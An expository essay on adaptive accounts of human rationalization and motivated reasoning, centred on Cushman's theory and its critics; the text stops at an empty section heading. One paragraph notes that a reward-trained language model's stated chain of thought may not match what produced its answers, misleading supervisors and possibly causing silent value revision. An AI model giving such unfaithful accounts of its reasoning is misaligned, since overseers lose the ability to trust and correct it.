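# Adaptive accounts of rationalization and motivated reasoning

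## What rationalization is and what an adaptive account must explain

People rationalize when they construct beliefs or desires that would justify an action or conclusion that had some other cause. They often come to hold these beliefs. For example, a gambler who has just bet on a horse thinks it more likely to win than she did a minute earlier, although she has learned nothing new about it. Psychologists have documented this kind of change since the 1950s and have mostly treated it as a failing. Adaptive accounts hold that the tendency to rationalize is useful on the whole, and that its usefulness helps explain why people have it.

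### Two definitions

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defines rationalization as what happens when a person acts, then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adjusts her own beliefs and desires to match. Rational action runs in the opposite order, from beliefs and desires to the act. For example, someone who wants to live and believes that a man is about to kill her may have good reason to shoot him. A rationalizer shoots him first and infers from having done so that he was a threat.

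Some cases are fairly easy to explain. A man who notices his flushed cheeks and decides that he is in love may simply be working out why he blushed. A guest who claims to have eaten the last cookie to spare others the awkwardness of taking it is protecting her reputation. The gambler is harder to explain because she convinces herself, and because she reasons backwards. She concludes that the horse is likely to win because she bet on it, when its chances can justify a bet but aren't improved by one.

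Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, begin with a different kind of case, in which Dana buys a newspaper and the seller mistakenly gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices right away, but thinks that a man who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers. As she walks away, she also thinks that a couple of last week's papers were wet, so she has been overpaying, and that nearly everyone keeps a mistake in their favour. If she had seen another customer keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

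On their definition, a person rationalizes when a factor that is poor evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads her to favour it and then distorts her search for a justification. The justification she settles on leaves that factor out. Dana's wish for the money makes her want keeping quiet to be permissible, and it also lowers the standard an excuse must meet. A rationalizer must also be at least minimally sincere, so a deliberate lie does not count.

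Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is not in itself a fault. A reader who hears that an ice cream manufacturers' group has found that ice cream adds three years to life may reasonably assume that the study is bad and go looking for the flaw. What separates her from Dana is that her suspicion rests on good grounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for telling such cases apart:

- If Dana's excuses had not been available, would she have stayed about as confident, whether by finding other excuses or by giving up on justification?
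- If she had not wanted the money, would she have found those excuses inadequate?

Answering yes to both questions suggests rationalization but does not prove it. A determined rationalizer sometimes finds an excellent argument that she would have accepted anyway. Also, no sharp line separates Dana from someone whose preference makes him only slightly more confident than he should be.

The definitions differ over timing. Dana settles on her conclusion before she looks for reasons, but she does some of her reasoning before she walks away with the money. In a commentary on Cushman's article, Ellis and Schwitzgebel point out that she might have given the $20 back if she had failed to find a tolerable excuse. Such advance rationalization precedes the action and helps to license it. Cushman accepts in his reply that it occurs.

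They also differ over whether rationalization is harmful by definition. Schwitzgebel and Ellis define it as damaging a person's thinking, whereas Cushman leaves open whether it damages or improves it. This difference matters more for what follows, because two people who disagree about whether rationalization is useful may be thinking of different cases. Cushman also concedes much of this in his reply, where he separates "self-serving" rationalization like Dana's from a "self-benefitting" kind that improves later reasoning. He leaves open whether one mechanism produces both.

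### Motivated reasoning and its limits

Dana's thinking is also an example of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants influences how she searches for and weighs evidence. The standard treatment is Kunda (1990), *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. According to Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, the term "motivated reasoning" now usually refers to cases in which directional goals dominate.

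Accuracy goals often reduce bias. For example, people who expect to have to defend their judgments rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But people can want to be accurate and also want to reach a particular conclusion, so they may think carefully and still be biased. In one study that Kunda discusses, people with a stake in raising the drinking age to 21 thought more about the arguments on both sides than people without one, but were also harsher on the arguments they disliked. She treats the result as suggestive only, because the groups also differed in how extreme their initial opinions were.

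Kunda's central claim is that people who want to believe something try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and believe it only if they can find enough support. They search memory for helpful facts and rules without noticing that the search is one-sided, and so maintain an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrows. In an experiment she ran with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong, introverts and extraverts learned either that extraversion was beneficial or that introversion was. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they had learned that extraversion was beneficial. But whichever trait was presented as beneficial, the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Motivation changed how people described themselves, but what they already knew about themselves kept the change small.

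This limit matters to any claim that rationalization is useful, because a person who could believe whatever they liked would soon lose track of their surroundings. It also explains why advance rationalization can fail, in which case Dana hands back the money.

It is less clear how much the motive contributes. Kunda suggests that it may only determine which question people ask themselves ("Am I extraverted?"), and that they then look for confirming instances out of ordinary habit. That habit serves people well in many other tasks, so motivated reasoning could be a by-product of it, with no function of its own. Hutmacher and colleagues say it is still unsettled what triggers motivated reasoning and how researchers can tell whether a biased judgment came from a motive at all. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study of coffee's dangers might be protecting a pleasure or her idea of herself as a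 coffee drinker.

Rationalization and motivated reasoning overlap, but each can occur without the other. Someone about to go on a date with a stranger may talk herself into thinking well of that person before she has done anything that needs justifying. A person who jumps back from a snake and then concludes that snakes must be dangerous has rationalized her jump, even though she does not want snakes to be dangerous.

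### Mechanism and function

Two theories have dominated psychologists' explanations of why people bring their attitudes into line with their actions. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from the 1950s, holds that conflict among a person's beliefs, desires and actions is unpleasant, and that this discomfort motivates her to remove the conflict. She cannot undo an action, so she has to change a belief or a desire instead. Later researchers narrowed the theory. The evidence Kunda reviews suggests that the discomfort arises mainly when people have freely done something with foreseeable bad consequences, which threatens their view of themselves as decent and sensible.

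In 1965, Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that doesn't require discomfort. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, his first postulate is that people learn about their own attitudes partly by watching what they do and in what circumstances, much as an observer would. Bem added that they rely on their behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. For example, a woman asked whether she likes brown bread may answer that she must, since she is always eating it.

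Dissonance theory and self-perception theory make opposite predictions about a case Greenwald (1975) describes, in which something reminds people of their original attitude just as they act against it. Dissonance theory predicts that they will change their attitude more, because the conflict is harder to ignore, while self-perception theory predicts that they will change it less, because they now have a clear internal cue and don't need to infer their attitude. Experiments have detected real discomfort, which is evidence against self-perception as a complete explanation. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, commenting on Cushman, apply self-perception theory where attitudes are weak or still forming, and dissonance theory where a person has a strong commitment to protect.

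Whichever theory is right about a given case, it describes the mechanism by which the change comes about. A trait's function is what it is good for, which explains why natural selection or learning would have favoured it. Cushman compares dissonance theory with the statement that people eat because they are hungry. This is true, but it doesn't explain why hunger evolved, which has to do with the body's need for food. Similarly, even if a drive to reduce dissonance explained every case of rationalization, we would still need to explain why people have that drive.

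Rationalization is puzzling because consistency alone is of little benefit. Suppose a man wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. The sensible correction is to turn around. If he rationalizes instead, he decides that he never wanted cookies or that they are in the living room. His mind is now consistent, but he is worse off because he has changed a desire or belief to fit a mistaken action. Cushman argues that if every action resulted from either sound reasoning or error, rationalization could only do harm, because sound reasoning leaves nothing to repair and an error is a bad guide to what to believe or want. An adaptive account must identify something a person gains by changing her mind rather than correcting the action or telling others a story she does not believe.

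### Where actions come from

One place to look for that gain is in the sources of behaviour other than reasoning. Cushman distinguishes four influences on what people do.

The planning system predicts the outcomes of possible actions from a person's beliefs and picks the one that best satisfies her desires. Someone who wants coffee uses it to work out that she must grind beans, find a filter and heat water. The habit system repeats actions that brought rewards in the past, without predicting what they will bring this time. Out of habit, a father may flip on the light as he enters a bedroom, even though the baby is asleep there and he wants the room dark. Instincts are innate tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, as when a crawling infant pulls back from a drop.

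Cushman uses "norms" narrowly to mean tendencies to act that people pick up from those around them. A woman who keeps kosher because it just feels right is following a norm. If she does it to get along with her religious friends, or because she believes God asks it of her, she is planning, since she acts on a belief and a desire.

Each of these influences amounts to a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. Only the planning system derives its policy from beliefs and desires. When the father's hand moves out of habit and he explains that he wanted to see where he was going, he describes a calculation that never took place. This division is a simplification, because most choices mix several influences. A person may crave cocaine out of habit and plan carefully how to get it, for example. Psychologists also dispute whether habit or instinct can be cleanly separated from reasoning.

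### Four standards

"Useful" and "rational" are slippery words here, and an account of rationalization can succeed by one standard and fail by another. At least four are in play:

- **Biological fitness:** whether a tendency to rationalize helped people to survive and leave descendants, on average and over the long run.
- **True belief:** whether it leaves people with a more accurate picture of the world and of themselves.
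- **Present goals:** whether it helps a person to get what she now wants.
- **Morality:** whether it leads people to act rightly.

Dana's reasoning serves her present goals, since she is $19 better off, but it does badly by the standards of morality and true belief, because she has accepted an argument that she would reject from anyone else. The damage to belief can spread to other people. If the seller proved that last week's papers had been dry, Dana would find another excuse, because the first was never her real reason for her conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Ellis count this obstruction of honest argument among the main harms of rationalization.

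Rationalization can have mixed results when judged by whether it produces true beliefs. Someone who jumps back from a snake and decides that snakes are dangerous has learned something true about many snakes. But if she also decides that this belief made her jump, she is wrong about her own mind. Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg, two of Cushman's critics, observe that rationalization always introduces some false belief about one's own mind, so its other benefits have to outweigh it.

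Rationalization can also work against a person's present goals. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz describes a man who hides his growing credit card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. If he comes to believe it, he may go on lying until he loses the marriage he wants to keep. D'Cruz allows that a tendency could defeat people's own aims in this way and still raise their fitness. A tendency that raised fitness in the past may also be less useful now. The Weinbergs doubt that tendencies formed when conditions changed more slowly give good guidance on saving for a pension, a decision people make rarely and with little feedback.

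Rationalization can increase fitness without being moral. The psychologist Jesse Graham cites manifest destiny, the nineteenth-century American doctrine of a God-given right to expand across the continent, as a shared story that justified atrocities. Such stories can benefit a group by binding it together, while distorting the truth and harming everyone outside the group. Cushman accepts this, and mainly argues that rationalization increased biological fitness on average.

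### Three proposed functions, and why they bear on AI

Three proposals about the function of rationalization have serious defenders. Cushman proposes that it lets people draw on habit, instinct and custom in explicit reasoning, by turning the actions these produce into beliefs and desires they can use to plan. A second proposal is that it helps people argue and protect their reputations, since those who have good reasons ready, and believe them, are better at persuading others and escaping blame. The Harmon-Joneses argue that it keeps people committed to a course of action by weakening thoughts that would lead them to abandon it.

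The question also applies to AI, because developers shape its behaviour with reward. Reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever actions earned reward, produces a policy, and psychologists use the same mathematics to model human habits. A language model trained this way can also generate explanations of its behaviour, and it may produce a chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Rewarding good answers does not guarantee that the stated reasons match the process that produced those answers. If they do not match, people who rely on them to supervise the system may be misled. If the system then acts on those reasons or learns from them, the result could be value revision, a lasting change in its goals, which would be silent if the system did not detect it. Because natural selection did not build these systems, an adaptive argument about AI has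 to show that something in training or use rewards rationalizing.

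## How explicit reasoning could learn from habit, instinct and custom

A person who jumps back from a snake may know nothing about snakes, but her jump is still informative. Many snakes are venomous, and over many generations natural selection favoured people who kept away from them. Cushman argues that rationalization lets people use information of this kind, which their instincts, habits and customs reflect but which they cannot consult directly when they plan. His argument has four steps:

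1. Natural selection, reward and cultural transmission have shaped instincts, habits and norms, so these mostly lead people to do useful things.
2. What is useful depends on the facts, so the actions reflect the facts. People recoil from snakes because snakes have been dangerous.
3. The planning system works only with beliefs and desires, and an instinct contains neither. But a person can work out which beliefs and desires would have made her action rational.
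4. If she adopts those beliefs and desires, she can use them the next time she plans.

She is wrong about why she jumped but right that snakes are often dangerous, so Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction". In Bem's self-perception theory, people learn about their attitudes by watching what they do. Cushman thinks they also create new beliefs and desires, which guide their later choices. He compares people to Jason Bourne, the film spy with amnesia who works out what to believe and want from the skills his agency drilled into him.

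She gains from the belief even though she was already avoiding snakes, because she can apply it to new situations, whereas an instinct or custom covers only certain ones. Cushman's example is a Fijian taboo that forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic and pose special risks to fetuses and infants. A mother who avoids them only because everyone else does has no reason to worry about anything the taboo leaves out. If she concludes from her own avoidance that they are dangerous, she can work out that she should not feed them to her baby or to a sick relative. She could also infer from the other mothers' avoidance that they think the food is dangerous, and decide that they are probably right. Cushman regards rationalization as much the same as theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, but applied to oneself.

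The Fijian taboo illustrates Cushman's theory better than it supports it. In a commentary on Cushman's article, the psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that most of the mothers in the original study told interviewers that the foods could harm their babies, and many gave further reasons, such as other people's disapproval. At least by the time they were interviewed, the mothers were not following the custom blindly. The interviews do not show whether they inferred the danger from their own avoidance, as Cushman's theory would have it, or learned the reason from their elders along with the rule.

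### Working backwards from an action

Reinforcement learning starts from a goal and an environment and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed actions and infers the goals, and sometimes the beliefs, that would best explain them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations, describes inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward function that makes the observed behaviour approximately optimal. A related method, Bayesian inverse planning, treats the behaviour as coming from a roughly rational planner and infers what the planner intended.

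Cushman describes natural selection in the same terms. Selection starts from facts about the environment and what increases fitness, and produces an instinctive policy. A rationalizer starts from that policy and produces beliefs that roughly correspond to the facts about the environment, and desires that roughly correspond to what increases fitness. These beliefs and desires represent facts about the world, even though no beliefs or desires produced the policy.

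This raises an obvious difficulty, because many different beliefs would explain the same action. Someone who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite, but she might also conclude that they shoot crossbows. Cushman's answer is that people weigh how well a belief explains the action against how plausible it was to begin with. Bayes' rule states how to combine the two:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

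*a* is the action, *d* a set of desires and *b* a set of beliefs. The last term is the prior, the probability of those desires and beliefs before she considers the action. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those desires and beliefs would act as she did. Multiplying the two and rescaling so the results add up to one gives the posterior, the probability she should assign to them after considering the action.

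For example, suppose she wants to avoid injury, so that only her beliefs are in doubt, and she starts out fairly sure that snakes are harmless.

| Belief | Prior | Likelihood of recoiling | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes bite | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Snakes shoot crossbows | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.0004 |
| Snakes are harmless | 0.7999 | 0.1 | 0.07999 | 0.31 |

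The three products add up to about 0.26, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. After recoiling, she should raise her probability that snakes bite from 0.2 to about 0.69. The crossbow theory explains her action slightly better than the biting theory, but it started out so implausible that its probability remains below one in two thousand.

She cannot tell from the action whether to change a belief or a desire, because recoiling also makes sense for someone who thinks snakes are harmless but wants to be far away from them. Cushman thinks either change would improve her later decisions. Their effects would differ, though. If a zookeeper showed her that a particular snake had no venom, she would have reason to give up the belief, but a plain dislike of snakes could remain.

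She also does not always learn something from recoiling. Someone who jumps at every sudden movement, for example, learns nothing about snakes from jumping at one. If she would have recoiled with a probability of 0.5 whatever snakes were like, every prior in the table would be multiplied by the same number, and the posteriors would equal the priors.

Cushman claims only that rationalization approximates this arithmetic, not that people actually do it. He says that simpler processes, such as reducing dissonance, might produce roughly the same results.

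### When the inference goes wrong

The likelihoods in the table describe how a planner would behave, but an instinct produced the recoil, so the inference is sound only if the instinct responds to danger roughly as a planner would. If the instinct makes her recoil nine times out of ten whether or not snakes bite, her recoil is no evidence that they do, and her probability should stay at 0.2. She will still raise it to 0.69 if she assumes that she recoiled for a reason.

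Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, demonstrates a similar error mathematically, using a model of agents whose decisions combine a fast, automatic system with a slow, calculating one. An observer who assumes that these agents are fully rational can infer the wrong goals from their behaviour and recommend changes that leave them worse off. He then adapts a simple inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to allow for both systems, and the adapted algorithm infers the goals correctly.

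This shows that a rationalizer's false explanation of her action can do harm when the fast system distorts her choices instead of adding information. It does not refute Cushman, who expects her to be wrong about why she acted and claims only that she ends up with useful beliefs and desires. But it suggests that she could do better by reasoning that she recoiled from a snake by instinct, that instincts of this sort usually respond to danger, and that snakes are therefore probably dangerous. She would reach the same useful belief without forming a false one about her own mind.

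The cognitive scientist Rebecca Saxe and the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle note that people sometimes explain a puzzling action by habit ("I always do that") or custom ("it's what we do"), and they ask Cushman when people do this and when they rationalize. His article offers part of an answer. People interpret one another's behaviour as goal-directed far more often than it is, and he suggests that this bias exists because it helps them extract useful beliefs and desires. The bias might instead exist for some other reason, in which case the fiction that the behaviour was goal-directed would be a shortcut people cannot avoid.

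Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg describe a drawback of the shortcut. A worker sees older colleagues relying on their pensions, unconsciously copies them, and saves little for retirement. He then explains his low savings to himself in some other way. If he knew that he was copying his colleagues, he could more easily notice that their pension plan was more generous than his. The Weinbergs add that someone who looks only for rational explanations of his behaviour will never consider less flattering ones, such as a bias towards spending now. A similar limit applies to machines. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Bayesian methods for inferring intentions typically consider only a finite or simple set of candidate goals. The paper's own system writes its hypotheses as short programs, so it can consider many more. The table above lists three beliefs, but a real rationalizer can choose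 only from those she thinks of herself.

Repeated rationalization can also inflate a belief or feeling, a problem that the philosopher Kyle Stanford and the psychologists Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka raise in their commentary on Cushman. They imagine a man who walks his dog along the road instead of the river, partly for reasons he isn't aware of, and who decides that he must be afraid of the river path. The next day the same unconscious influences are still at work, and now he has his fear as well. If he keeps rationalizing, he will end up terrified of the river. The snake example shows how quickly this can happen. If the woman treats a second recoil as new evidence, her probability that snakes bite rises from 0.69 to 0.95, and a third recoil takes it above 0.99. She should have counted the instinct only once, because it caused all three recoils.

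### What habits can teach

Instincts and customs can reflect dangers that a person has never met, so it is easy to see what she might learn from them. It is harder to see what she might learn from her habits, because her habits and plans both develop from her own experience and respond to the same rewards. For example, someone who habitually flips the switch on entering a room already knows that switches turn on lights, and someone who concludes that he likes cake because he habitually eats it could have learned that from the first slice.

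Cushman suggests two ways a habit might still improve a person's beliefs. First, the person may have forgotten the facts that gave rise to the habit. People often remember that they liked a restaurant without remembering what they ate, and they might reconstruct some of the details from the feeling that remains. Second, the person may never have noticed the facts, because people learn habits and beliefs through separate processes and can acquire a good habit without paying attention to why it works.

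Improving desires is more difficult, because the planning and habit systems start from the same basic rewards. But the two systems can differ in how they value things that lead to a reward but are not rewarding in themselves. In chess, the value of a move depends on how likely it is to lead to checkmate. A planner estimates this by looking ahead through possible continuations, which quickly become too numerous to follow. Habit learning works backwards from checkmate, strengthening the moves that led to it. Because the two methods estimate the same value in different ways, they make different mistakes. A player's habit of making a certain move may therefore reflect a value that she could not have found by looking ahead.

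Habits can also suggest subgoals, the intermediate aims into which people divide a long task. Cushman describes a tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving. She explains that she wanted to gain an advantage while her opponent was on the defensive. She already had the habit and wanted to win the point, but the explanation gives her an explicit aim, to serve and volley, which she can build into a plan for the rest of the match. Dividing a task into good subgoals is a hard problem in theories of planning, so this could be a real benefit.

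The philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach doubt that people rationalize habits. They argue that a habit either suits the situation or misfires. If it suits the situation, the action serves the purpose for which the person formed the habit, so she already has the relevant belief and desire and doesn't need to invent them. If it misfires, as when a parent turns on the light in a sleeping baby's room, the natural response is "I forgot the baby was sleeping", which admits a mistake rather than rationalizing it. The cake eater has something to rationalize only if he sees good reasons to stop, and then he is giving in to temptation against his better judgment rather than just acting out of habit.

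Cushman replies that Berthelette and Kalbach are right about one kind of habit. A pianist who practises a piece until she can play it automatically began with deliberate actions, and she had reasons for them from the start. But people also form habits directly from past rewards, by storing how well an action has worked in a given situation. Such a habit never depended on a belief about why the action works, so the person may still be able to discover why. This shows that Berthelette and Kalbach's first option does not cover every successful habit, but not that people like the tennis player extract subgoals from their habits or play better when they do.

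### Exchanges in other directions

Rationalization is one case of what Cushman calls representational exchange, the movement of information between decision systems that store it in different forms. Arithmetic shows the advantages of each form. Most people remember that 25 + 25 is 50 but have to work out 26 + 52. Remembering is faster and takes less effort, but the rules of addition work for every sum. A cashier who makes change all day benefits from memorizing the common sums, and someone who has memorized many sums might benefit from working out the rule behind them.

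Information often moves from planning to habit. A downhill skier who has walked an Olympic course can imagine skiing it again and again in her hotel room. When she races at nearly 80 miles an hour, she has no time to plan, but she has already trained the responses she needs. Computer scientists have used the same idea since the early 1990s, in programs that learn from simulated as well as real experience.

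*Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) describes a training procedure that turns a planning model into a "habitual" one that can act without planning. In each situation, the habitual model generates several possible actions, and a second component, called a critic, scores them and picks the best. Five candidate actions were enough for satisfactory performance.

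Habit can also inform planning without rationalization. *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (Han, Tani and Doya, 2021) describes a neural network in which habit and planning share a set of internal variables. Reinforcement learning shapes the prior distribution of these variables, which produces habitual behaviour. To pursue a particular goal, the network adjusts the variables to fit both its observations and that goal. Han and colleagues tested it on a navigation task with camera images. The network combines habit and planning without inferring from its habits what it must have believed or wanted, so the need to combine the two does not by itself explain why people rationalize.

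People also learn from each other, and Cushman distinguishes several ways they do so. Imitation means copying what someone does, while emulation means working out the other person's goal and finding one's own way to reach it. A guest who notices that nobody is touching the roast beef may infer that something is wrong with it. If she skips it only to avoid standing out, she has learned what the others expect of her but nothing about the beef. People can also come to value a custom for its own sake. Cushman considers this the most lasting change because it affects both their habits and their plans.

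Thought experiments come closest to rationalization. A physicist can imagine how objects would move, relying on expectations she acquired by watching things fall and collide, and then look for a law that would explain what she imagined. Here too she draws an explicit theory out of a skill she could not have put into words. But she can test her theory with an experiment, whereas someone explaining her own behaviour often has no such check.

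### Self-serving and self-benefitting rationalization

Ellis and Schwitzgebel object that the most typical rationalizers, such as Dana with her extra $19, have nothing to learn from what they did. It is hard to see what information Dana could be extracting, since she already knows that she wants the money and can't learn anything reliable about newspapers or fairness from her excuses. They also doubt that explaining rationalization as a transfer of information would work for cases like hers.

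They object that Dana's excuses are not her real reasons, so refuting them will not change her mind. This objection seems at first to apply to Cushman's own examples too, since the belief that snakes were dangerous was not what made the woman recoil.

But the philosopher Adina Roskies points out in her commentary that if people adopt the beliefs they make up, those beliefs can cause their later actions, and later explanations that mention them will be true. When the woman decides next month not to camp near a snake pit, her belief may be her actual reason. If so, a critic could change her mind by showing her that the snakes were harmless. Dana's excuses would count as actual reasons only if she kept to them when they cost her money.

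Cushman's main response is to distinguish two functions of rationalization, using the psychologist Tomer Ullman's names for them. Self-serving rationalization presents a person's behaviour in a favourable light, to herself or to others, and generally makes her reasoning worse. Self-benefitting rationalization transfers information between decision systems and generally improves her reasoning. Either kind can help or harm her in a given case, so the distinction does not depend on the outcome.

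Cushman also extends the theory to advance rationalization. Suppose a diner's habits favour cake for dessert, but her reasoning favours tea because she has already eaten enough. Before ordering, she reasons that it is Lisa's birthday and Lisa would be disappointed if she didn't have some cake. Cushman thinks information can pass from habit to reasoning in such a case, because the habit may reflect something worth knowing. But a diner who was making excuses for her sweet tooth could reason the same way, and her behaviour at the table would look the same.

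Whether someone fully or only half believes a rationalization matters in cases of self-sabotage, such as D'Cruz's example of the indebted husband. D'Cruz notes that someone who only half believes a flattering story may drop it when enough is at stake. A scientist who tells herself that her critics cannot grasp her original ideas may start listening to those critics as a tenure decision approaches, but not if she fully believes the story. D'Cruz concludes that whether rationalization is beneficial on average depends on how often people start from habit, instinct and custom, and how often from wishful thinking.

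Cushman accepts that this is a question for experiments. Ullman's commentary gives one reason to expect the results to count against his account. If people rationalize to extract information, they should explain their own behaviour and other people's in much the same way. But a student who fails to study for a test blames the dull material, and thinks a classmate who did the same is lazy, when both may simply have been tired and hungry. An account of rationalization as inference has to explain why the conclusions so often favour the person drawing them.

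Some evidence does support Cushman's theory. The psychologist Wim De Neys describes studies that use a well-known puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Researchers asked people for the first answer that occurred to them, then let them think it over. People who reasoned well often had the right answer immediately but could not properly explain it until they had thought about it. Cushman counts this as self-benefitting rationalization, because they found sound reasons for an answer they had reached by intuition. The studies show that people who look for reasons after the fact can find good ones. To support his theory fully, they would also have to show that people who found the reasons did better on later problems.

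Saxe and Nettle ask for tests of this kind. If Cushman is right, training people to rationalize should improve their plans, preventing them from rationalizing should make their plans worse, and people who often rationalize should plan better than people who rarely do. Saxe and Nettle mention cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine the thoughts behind their behaviour, as a possible example of the benefit. The therapy reduces self-harm and improves problem solving, but this is only weak support, since it also teaches people to challenge their explanations. Saxe and Nettle also note that people who constantly dwell on what they have done are prone to depression and anxiety, and do not plan especially well.

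Until someone runs such tests, the distinction between two functions makes the theory too hard to refute, because a defender can classify every harmful example as self-serving. It also leaves room for rival explanations of the same behaviour. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think that people rationalize mainly to manage their reputations, while the Harmon-Joneses think that people do it so they can act without hesitation. Other critics doubt that the effects are large enough to need much explanation.

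### Whether people need the explicit beliefs

The philosopher Neil Levy accepts that explicit beliefs can make people more flexible, but doubts that this explains why they rationalize. He argues that Cushman's picture of reasoning is too intellectual. People respond flexibly to their surroundings all the time without spelling out what they believe, and most of their beliefs are dispositions they may never put into words. If unconscious processes already produce intelligent behaviour, it is unclear what people gain by turning them into explicit beliefs.

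People may even lose by rationalizing. Levy gives the example of cult members who become more committed after their prophecy of the end of the world fails, apparently because they need to explain why they have given up so much. He also cites an experiment in which shoppers' choices among identical products depended mostly on where each one lay on the table, but the shoppers described differences in quality that did not exist. A shopper who believes her own explanation may pay extra for the same product next time. In Levy's view, people in these situations would do better not to form the explicit belief. He thinks an important function of rationalization is to make people's thinking available to others, who can then predict it, learn from it and criticize it.

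In his reply, Cushman defends the claim that people really do reason. He uses "reasoning" to mean what the planning system does, and he cites experiments in which people learn models of how the world works and use them to choose. A thermostat doesn't do this, though it can be convenient to describe it as wanting the room to be warmer.

This answers critics who suspect that beliefs and desires are only a way of talking. Levy's objection needs a different answer, because someone can use a model of the world without being able to state what is in it. The case for explicit beliefs is strongest when a person faces a situation that her habits and instincts do not cover, as the Fijian mother does when she has a sick relative to feed. It is weak for the shopper, who could have just bought the nearest pair of stockings.

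### Which system should correct the other

In the original theory, information flowed in one direction, from what a person did to what she believes and wants. The legal scholar Dan Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak argue in their commentary that people facing a hard decision adjust everything at once. For example, as they begin to favour one job offer, its advantages come to seem more important and its drawbacks less so, until the choice looks obvious. Cushman accepts that beliefs, desires and inclinations influence each other in both directions, often before anyone acts. But if the diner's reasons can change to fit her taste for cake, she could also learn to prefer tea because of her reasons, so the theory has to specify which of the two should change.

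Cushman amends it with an idea from research on metacontrol, the process of choosing which decision system to trust in a given situation. Psychologists usually study metacontrol as a way of choosing what to do, but Cushman proposes that it could also determine the direction of an exchange, so that people keep the more trustworthy attitude and revise the other. He compares the mind to a company with headquarters in both New York and Los Angeles. The company could unify by moving both to Topeka, but it would do better to find out which office performs well and move the other one there.

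This explains why people do not learn from every action. Someone who jumps away from a snake and then sees that it is made of rubber will probably decide that her instinct misfired, not that rubber snakes are dangerous. Cushman does not specify how to put this into mathematics, but the earlier example suggests one way. Suppose the woman thinks there is an even chance that her recoil was a response to danger, as the table assumes, and an even chance that she would have recoiled nine times out of ten from any snake, harmless or not. Her chance of recoiling from a harmless snake is then the average of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.5. Because she trusts the instinct less, her probability that snakes bite should rise from 0.2 to only about 0.31, instead of 0.69.

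The amendment makes the theory more plausible, but it requires people to have some idea of how reliable their instincts, habits and customs are, which is hard to get for rare decisions such as saving for a pension or choosing whom to marry. It is also in tension with the idea of a useful fiction, because a person has to treat an instinct as an instinct in order to discount it, while a rationalizer takes it for a reason of her own. Metacontrol could resolve this if it weighs the systems without her awareness, so that she changes her beliefs by the right amount but misunderstands why. Experiments would also need to test whether people's unconscious judgments of how far to trust each system are that good.

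### Adaptive values and moral ones

Even a perfectly calibrated rationalizer would still be learning from processes that do not select for moral goodness. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave descendants, and cultural evolution favours customs that last and spread. When she adopts the desires that would justify her instincts and customs, she shifts her values toward what these processes favour.

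Jesse Graham argues that this is especially dangerous when whole groups do it, as they did with manifest destiny. A nation at war may conclude that its enemies are evil and that God wants them destroyed, and people who commit white supremacist hate crimes often appeal to loyalty and purity.

Cushman defends learning from custom with the example of a child who has no inclination to copy anyone. Given a recipe for bread, she sees no reason for the yeast, the kneading or even the oven, and tries to work out for herself how to bake. Most people would prefer bread made by an apprentice who followed the recipe. He thinks customs are generally like the recipe, in that anyone can improve on parts of them but hardly anyone would do better by ignoring them. He also acknowledges that most people in some societies once thought it acceptable to whip a child, a wife or a slave, and that progress has depended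 on people who refused to follow such customs.

The same issue arises in moral philosophy. Many philosophers seek reflective equilibrium by adjusting their principles and their intuitions about particular cases until the two agree. Sceptics ask why anyone who has reasoned carefully should defer to an intuition, which is at best a rough guide. Cushman answers that reasoning can find the best way to satisfy people's desires but cannot by itself improve those desires, whereas intuitions may contain information about which desires are worth having. However, he counts a desire as improved if it makes people biologically fitter, and he leaves philosophers to decide whether they want that kind of improvement.

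## How rationalization could serve argument and reputation

If Cushman is right, rationalizing would benefit even someone living alone on an island, because she could still learn from her instincts and habits. Rival theories hold that she would have little use for it, because reasons are mainly for other people. The best known is the argumentative theory, which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and developed in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They propose that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them.

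### Why speakers need arguments

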